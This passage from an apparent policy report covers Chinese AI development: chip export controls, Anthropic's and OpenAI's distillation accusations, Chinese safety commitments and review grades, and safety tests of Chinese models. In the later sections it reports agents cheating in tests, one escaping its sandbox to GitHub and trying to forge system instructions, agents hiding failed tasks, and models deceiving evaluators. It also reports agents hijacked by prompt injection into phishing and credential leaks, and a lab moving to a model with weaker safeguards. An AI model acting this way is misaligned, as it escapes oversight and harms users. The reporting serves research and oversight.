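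The procurement records are weak evidence that DeepSeek cooperated with the military, because the company publishes its weights and a military buyer can use them without its help. The official said DeepSeek's support went beyond publishing weights but released no documents to prove it. Washington still has reason for concern, because the military can use open models regardless of what DeepSeek's managers intended.

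### Slower models or faster self-sufficiency?

The argument that export controls slow Chinese developers rests partly on the developers' own complaints. Huawei's Richard Yu and, according to the leaked minutes, Liang Wenfeng have said that a shortage of computing power has held back their models. Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe and DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei hardware suggest that the shortage is real, although founders have an obvious reason to blame chips for a model's weaknesses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap with leading US models to widen in the near term.

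Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. Developers that could rent Nvidia chips had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, but now some have a reason to. In July 2025, StepFun announced an alliance of model developers and chipmakers, including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads. Chan thinks the shift could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it was "a matter of time" before developers trained leading models on Huawei's chips.

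It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in August 2025 it warned companies against buying Nvidia's H20 even though Washington allowed the sales. The government would probably have pushed developers towards Huawei without the controls, but more slowly and against more resistance. Other US controls make self-sufficiency harder by restricting memory and chipmaking equipment, although leaks weaken those too. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reporting that a gap in the rules for chip factories may be letting high-end chips reach China.

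Export controls can slow Chinese models for a few years and still strengthen domestic suppliers later. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. How American policymakers weigh these effects depends largely on when they expect a lead in AI to matter most. Those who expect decisive advances before 2030 might accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s to delay Kimi K4, while those who expect a long contest would worry more about losing the influence over Chinese developers that Nvidia's sales now give Washington.

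## Distillation: what the detection reports show

Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of using Claude's answers without permission to train their own models, and OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Their reports contain good evidence that Chinese developers collected American models' output on a large scale. The evidence that this improved the Chinese models, and of how much, is far weaker.

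### How distillation works and when companies allow it

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A developer that wants its model to write better code might send the teacher 10,000 programming problems, run the programs it returns and discard those that fail. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

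Much distillation is ordinary. Anthropic accepts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the method is legitimate, and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. China's "AI + Manufacturing" policy also supports distillation for industrial models.

The dispute is about permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from November 2026. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, but Anthropic alleges that many of the accounts involved used stolen payment cards and false identities, which is more serious than breaking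 a supplier's terms.

American laboratories object to distillation partly because it lets a competitor acquire skills for much less than they cost to develop. Anthropic also says that distillation makes export controls look ineffective, because people credit Chinese engineering with progress that came "in significant part" from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

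### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published its first accusations on 23 February 2026 and a longer set that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic counts exchanges, each made up of a request to Claude and the reply.

| Report | Company | Period counted | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million |
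| February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| September | MiniMax, SenseTime | – | no count |

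The September counts add up to 189.9 million. Adding the 16 million from February gives about 206 million, which probably explains why some sources put the total just under 200 million and others just over. Anthropic gives no overall total in its September account of distillation.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic had also accused Alibaba. The letter reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. The figures are compatible. If Alibaba sent the other 122 million or so exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, it averaged about 2.2 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

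According to Anthropic, the February campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. Alibaba later collected the written reasoning of two Claude Opus models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude in secret and presented Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some of the requests the two companies passed on contained very sensitive material, including working credentials for a Russian government database. If the allegation is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time, rather than by running the published weights themselves, may have been scoring Claude.

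### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans, and saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

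The September report gives fewer details of this kind, although Anthropic claims high confidence in its findings. Alibaba's requests shared a fixed prompt, which Anthropic used to tie the accounts to one coordinated effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The shared prompt is good evidence that one group ran the accounts, but it doesn't identify the group. The traffic from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi included conversations between each company's own models and its users. Few outsiders would have those conversations, although a service that passes requests to several models might keep copies.

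Resellers make attribution harder. Uren describes a grey market that sells Claude access to students, professors and hobbyists in China as well as to AI companies. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it could have assigned some exchanges to the wrong company. The counts could also be too low, because a developer can buy saved conversations from a reseller without querying Claude. Anthropic says that SenseTime did this and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

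Other sources give some support to Anthropic's accusations. OpenAI told a House committee about similar activity by DeepSeek employees, according to the online journal Just Security. In September, three US security agencies warned about distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Exame lists the six companies the agencies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Anthropic has accused all of these except StepFun. The agencies may have drawn on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports, so their warning isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

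### The case against Kimi K3

At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users trying to expose its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users in all and had stopped the activity by 28 July. It linked a core group to Moonshot but was not sure that everyone involved belonged to the same operation. It also said that nobody had broken into its systems.

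Business Today raises the possibility that this material helped train Kimi K3. Most of it probably came too late, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the peak. Moonshot could have used the later material for another model.

In July, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios, citing government information, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the part about Fable. According to the report, Moonshot sent most of its requests to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

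Some of the better evidence comes from K3's own output. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This alone is weak evidence, because the recent web pages used to train models include some of Claude's writing. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which particular passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to extract from K3 than from the next closest model. That figure is for the most extreme passages, but ordinary web text is unlikely to explain such a large difference. K3 probably learned from Claude's output, perhaps through purchased conversations, but the study does not measure how much this improved the model.

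Moonshot denied the White House's allegation and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). It has attributed K3's gains to changes in architecture. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, but they spoke in July, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their reports on Moonshot's summer activity. Moonshot's explanation and the accusation could both be true, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers.

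China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral technique. According to a US official, Chinese officials had said at a private meeting in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

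Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. These sources are useful because many come from the people doing the work and do not depend on an American company's ability to identify its customers.

The documents describe distillation moving from university experiments into industry. Companies developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the training material. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In 2026, Meituan and Shanghai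 Jiao Tong researchers used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate agents on programming problems.

An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents, many from researchers linked to the Chinese military. One military unit could not send classified material to an outside model, so it used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. It could run this model entirely inside military networks.

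The examples mostly involve small student models with older American models as teachers, so they are weak evidence about how companies trained Kimi K3 or the latest Qwen. Reuters found no government documents instructing companies to distil American models, though Beijing encourages distillation in general. Some developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

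### How much could 200 million exchanges explain?

At 1,000 tokens per exchange, 200 million exchanges contain 200 billion tokens, or 1% of an assumed pretraining set of 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3. Coding sessions can be much longer. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 10% of the set, but much of that would be text that agents resend at every step. No single company had all 200 million exchanges. Distilled text on this scale can add to pretraining, but a developer still needs trillions of other tokens and the chips to train on them.

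Post-training needs far less material. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used 10,750 examples, and 200 million exchanges is about 18,600 times as many. Even if only one exchange in a hundred were worth keeping, 2 million would remain. A flagship model needs more than a university project, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, by far the smallest count in the February report, would still have been enough for a substantial set of examples.

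The number of exchanges differs from the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer customers' questions.

An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view is more plausible, because distillation could account for much of a model's improvement in coding or reasoning after pretraining, but it can't provide the pretrained model or make it cheap to run.

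### Proof of access and proof of benefit

Server logs can prove that a company obtained Claude's answers. Proving that the company benefited would also require evidence that a particular model was trained on those answers and would have been worse without them.

The best test of how much distillation helped would be to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on Claude's answers and the other on an equal amount of the developer's own material, and compare them on tasks neither had seen. Moonshot or Alibaba could do this with its own data, and outsiders could approximate it with an open model. Anthropic says that in its own research, training on fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks. This makes it plausible that Qwen and Kimi benefited, but Anthropic gives no figures that would show how much.

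Anthropic directly claims that Claude's reasoning helped train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May, so most of the 151 million exchanges counted between May and July came too late to train that model. Earlier exchanges may have helped train it, and the later ones could be more useful for its successor.

The companies' behaviour suggests that they thought the material was valuable. If they hadn't, MiniMax would have had little reason to switch so quickly to a new Claude model. If Chinese models improved more slowly at the copied skills after defences got better, that could be further evidence of the material's value, although the November chip rule could also cause a slowdown.

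### Defences

Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and unusually repetitive requests, and blocks those it confidently links to distillation. It can ask suspicious customers to verify their identity. It also shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

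Such defences may already have had an effect, since one of Reuters' sources partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5. Uren doubts that the US government can do much about the wider market, because ordinary customers fund it and sellers can adapt. He thinks action against specific companies is more promising, but expects Washington to avoid it for fear of damaging relations with China. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting over covert distillation that amounts to theft.

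### Do safeguards carry over?

Anthropic said in February that distilled models were "unlikely" to keep the original model's safeguards, but by September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer.

Distillation can leave out a model's safeguards. A student model trained on another model's answers cannot acquire filters that run outside that model. It can learn refusals only if the training data includes them, and a developer collecting solutions to coding problems has little reason to keep refusals. Developers can also choose which behaviour to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored subjects.

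A distilled model is not necessarily unsafe, because its developer can add its own refusal training and filters. A model built without distillation needs them just as much. If the developer of either kind of model publishes the weights, other people can train the refusals away.

Evidence on whether distillation transfers dangerous skills is limited. Anthropic says, without publishing figures, that its research found a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning applies across subjects. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking suggests that this transfer has limits, perhaps partly because of the teacher model's own safeguards.

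Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect cyber security material from Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

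## Safety commitments and disclosure: what outside reviews find

Zhipu promised in May 2024 to publish a policy on the severe risks of its most capable models, but two years later it had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework either.

### Three sets of promises

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and 12 other companies. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks from their models, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't. They had until February 2025 to publish a framework. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, compliance was patchy worldwide by October 2025, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

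In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely follow the Seoul text. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the state-backed research institute CAICT, organised the signing. Companies restated these promises at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not join them, though its 2024 signature still stands. By June 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a framework for severe risks, which was the main promise made in Seoul.

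The companies made the second round of promises through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and institutes. The association could not enforce them. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not seem set up to test models.

Thirteen companies have also made commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The two broadest outside reviews of 2026, by the Future of Life Institute and SemiAnalysis, did not check whether the companies have kept these commitments.

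### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Five companies answered the survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

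Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
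| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

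OpenAI's score is just below 2.3, the value of a C+, although the institute calls it a C+ in one place. Zhipu and Alibaba are only a hundredth of a point apart, so their order is not meaningful. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also got an F, so failing grades are not limited to Chinese companies.

The Chinese companies did worst on testing for dangerous capabilities, because they had published almost nothing for the reviewers to assess. They did best on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents. In this domain, Zhipu and Alibaba came just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. Outsiders can run a benchmark on a model without the developer's help, so this domain depends less than the others on what a company chooses to disclose. The reviewers cautioned that a good benchmark result shows only "basic functionality", but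 these results suggest that Zhipu and Alibaba do more safety work than their overall grades indicate.

The index also favours a kind of disclosure that is more common among American companies. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If a reviewer weighted the four equally, whistleblowing would count for an eighth of a company's overall score. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Under information sharing, companies could earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute had organised against building superintelligence. To reduce the bias, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, also runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

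If Zhipu published a safety framework as good as Anthropic's, its grade in that domain would rise from D- to B-, or about two points. Averaged over six domains, that would add a third of a point to its overall score and bring it to about 1.2, which is still a D. To close the gap, Zhipu would also have to publish serious tests and a plan for controlling very capable systems.

Zhipu currently relies on government guidance for that plan, an approach the reviewers described as "complete passivity". This is more worrying because, as Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as goals.

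The reviewers credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and having some means of responding to incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported signs that some lower-ranked companies might soon catch up. Six months later Meta had improved, but Zhipu had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. Two new indicators and a new panel member may account for some of the change.

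### What developers publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis looked only for safety test results. It examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had results by the day of release. Late results are a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw after release cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

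The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and published results for the largest would therefore get credit for only one of eight releases. The total also includes 116 research models that were never meant as products. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count their versions differently. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

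SemiAnalysis also found that, however versions are counted, none of the major Chinese developers had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of the main dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. DeepSeek states in a general document that it evaluates safety and runs simulated attacks on its models. That may well be true, but a customer can't use the document to find out what a particular version will do.

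State-backed testing has not filled the gap in disclosure. CAICT invited companies to register models for assessment in June and July 2026 and promised certificates and public results, according to *ChinAI #351*. In its earlier reporting, CAICT did not name most of the companies, so readers could learn that some models were risky but not which ones.

Technical papers sometimes reveal more. Colville read what Chinese laboratories had published in 2026 about agents that cheat during training or testing, and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. Its engineers reported that an agent had reached the code-sharing site GitHub by a route they had not blocked, and had tried to forge official system instructions. MiniMax was the least open, writing candidly about some kinds of cheating but not about whether its agents had tried to leave their test environment. DeepSeek thus discloses some problems despite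 its F, but it tends to report them as engineering results, without a policy on what it would do if they became serious.

Concordia AI tracks the field in its newsletter and in a report, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out on 14 July. Headlines in Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China* (2026) indicate several changes since the Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot moved to curb cyber offence with Kimi, and ByteDance set up an AI data and safety department that ranks alongside its main model team. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team and mostly finds, generates, cleans and checks training data, so its reported work is so far narrower than its name.

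### The Shanghai framework

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the fullest Chinese safety framework with Concordia AI and published it in July 2025. Like the frameworks of American companies, it sets out how to respond to specific dangers. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer must suspend development or deployment.

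The two organisations also applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models and published the results. They examined risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely covered, such as strategic deception, AI that does its own research, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw this as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were moving closer together in what they studied and how.

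However, the laboratory's framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. In the conference report by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also trains its own models, which gives its staff the skills to examine those of other developers, but a company might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a rival.

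### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers have binding duties under measures that took effect in 2023. A company whose public AI service could influence opinion must register it with the authorities and assess the security of its content. Under technical requirements published in 2024, assessors sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The requirements list 31 risks under five headings: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses.

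The first national standards on AI security followed in 2025 and also covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. China Media Project argues that regulators had written the Communist Party's control of information into standards with "safety" in the title. It adds that the companies that made the December 2024 pledge already knew these standards were coming. A Chinese developer's promise of "safety" can therefore mean something quite different from what a Western reader expects.

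Other duties concern particular products and events. Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a regulation on companion chatbots bans virtual partners for minors. *AI Safety in China #23* covers guidelines from September 2025 on how providers should respond to emergencies. It also describes a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law that expresses support for better oversight but adds no binding duties for developers.

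Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The rules can even reduce disclosure. Zhipu used to keep a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 found, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. Colville reports that the company has since taken the list down and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

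A safety framework focuses on what a model can do, whereas China's binding rules mostly focus on the service a company offers and its effect on users. If a new model can write a working attack on a web browser, a safety framework could delay its release or require stronger safeguards. The same model could still pass a Chinese content assessment if it correctly answered or refused the sampled questions. The 2023 measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, so they generally don't cover a powerful model in a developer's own laboratory or an industrial model that runs only inside a steelworks.

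Officials know about the dangers that these rules don't cover. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2026, warns that models might take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. SemiAnalysis points out that the framework imposes no duties that depend on a model's capability.

For the harms it does cover, Chinese law has a clear advantage over a voluntary framework, because a company cannot rewrite the law when a competitor pulls ahead. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba largely to this regulation, not to the companies' own leadership.

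### Safety as compliance

Graylin heard much the same from people he met around the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules, which they already found burdensome, and seldom as a research priority. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons got little attention, and the laboratories hardly considered loss of control. He doesn't name his contacts or say how many there were, but their accounts fit the published record.

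Several of them blamed American policy, arguing that a laboratory short of chips will cut corners on testing, so a government that cared about safety would let China have more computing power. The shortage is real, but it can't explain most of what the reviewers found missing. Writing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy doesn't require chips, and xAI and Mistral got an F even though American chip controls don't apply to them.

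Simple tests are cheap. Ten thousand questions with 2,000-token answers produce 20 million tokens, which would have cost about $17 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's list price in July. Long agent tests cost far more, and the most thorough evaluators also test versions of a model that the developer has to train specially never to refuse. A lack of compute could plausibly limit that kind of work. It could also take time from engineers who might otherwise test for safety, because they have to adapt models to Chinese chips.

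Weak government demand is probably a better explanation. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of advanced AI, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A company that treats safety as a matter of compliance has little reason to spend money on a risk that officials rank so low.

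Little pressure comes from outside the government either. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety groups in China have almost no funding, largely because the rules on charities make it hard for rich donors to support them. Charities must register and accept government supervision, and the law places their work under the Party's leadership. That leaves the state to decide how much attention AI safety gets.

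Triolo was more hopeful than Graylin after the same conference. He called Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of Chinese institutes able to evaluate frontier models. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly described researchers, while Graylin mostly described companies. If officials start to demand the tests that the Shanghai laboratory can already run, companies that follow the rules closely could change quite fast.

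### Weaker pledges in the United States

Defenders of the Chinese companies can reply that American laboratories disclose more but don't keep the commitments they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers largely agree. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the company acknowledged that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help someone cause real harm.

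Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. If he is right, American and Chinese companies could differ much less in how they would behave in a crisis than in their grades.

But the reply does not make the Chinese promises any stronger. Reviewers could tell that the American companies had weakened their pledges by comparing them with earlier versions. Zhipu has never published a full set of its internal rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have become stricter or looser since Seoul. American companies also give outsiders test results they can dispute, while DeepSeek's general statement on safety contains very little they can check.

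Open weights partly make up for this, because outsiders can test the model without asking the developer. But they usually get the weights on the same day as everyone else, so by the time they find a dangerous capability, people who want to misuse it already have the model.

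## Safety tests of Chinese models

Concordia AI tests models from 15 developers for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. The tests cover both Chinese and Western models, so the results are a useful starting point for comparing them.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores each model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, then combines the scores into a Risk Index. Consider a simplified index that multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model that scores 40 and answers 20% of them has an index of 8. If its successor scores 80 and answers 15%, the index rises to 12, even though the safeguards have improved.

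*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, on the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest risk index recorded for any model rose over the year it covers by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the worst model so far, so they can never fall, and they don't describe the typical model. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. The cyber offence indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined.

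Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. One likely reason is that refusal training teaches a model to reject harmful requests, such as questions about nerve agents. It does not address an AI agent that hides a failed task, because the request that agent received was usually harmless.

On 12 August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards could still have improved if capability grew faster. Concordia AI had also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and changes to the tests could explain part of the increase. The rise was not limited to Chinese models.

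### CAISI on hijacked agents and censorship

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the security of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, according to *Red Lines*, an assessment for the Center for a New American Security (Remler, 2026). Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and passed on login details.

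The 12-fold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The American rate was at most 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%, but DeepSeek's agents could have obeyed 12% of the time or 90%. In another test that Remler cites, almost 77% of prompt injections succeeded against DeepSeek's R1, compared with 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview. That ratio is slightly under three, so the size of DeepSeek's disadvantage depends heavily on the test.

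Evidence on the safeguards of models newer than R1 is mixed. Remler reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biological questions. But in July 2026, *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had needed very little effort to get past DeepSeek's cyber security safeguards.

CAISI also measured political censorship. It asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Mandarin and English, and calculated how many of the Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. The original R1 scored 9.3% in Mandarin and 0.9% in English. A version released four months later scored 25.7% and 15.9%. In December 2025, CAISI put Kimi K2 Thinking at around 25% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B at around 14%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

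Remler concludes that newer, better Chinese models follow the Party line more closely. The second version of R1 followed it more closely than the first, but Qwen3-Next came out later and scored well below that second version. In English, the original R1 scored lower than the American models. Chinese developers all face the same rules on political content, yet their models differ a lot in how closely they follow the Party line.

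NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found much higher rates than CAISI in 2025. It tested five Chinese models on ten false claims that Chinese state-affiliated media were already promoting, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The models repeated the claim or avoided the question 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. Choosing such claims and counting evasion as failure should make NewsGuard's rates higher than CAISI's. NewsGuard tested Western models on only two of the ten claims, which is too few for a precise comparison.

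Political training may also affect work that has little to do with politics. Remler cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject Beijing considers sensitive. The increase is relative, for example from 20% to 30%. A charity that works on Tibet could therefore get less secure code for its website even if it asked R1 nothing about politics.

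### CAICT's tests of coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models in July 2025. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium and three low, and put one in its safest category, "controllable".

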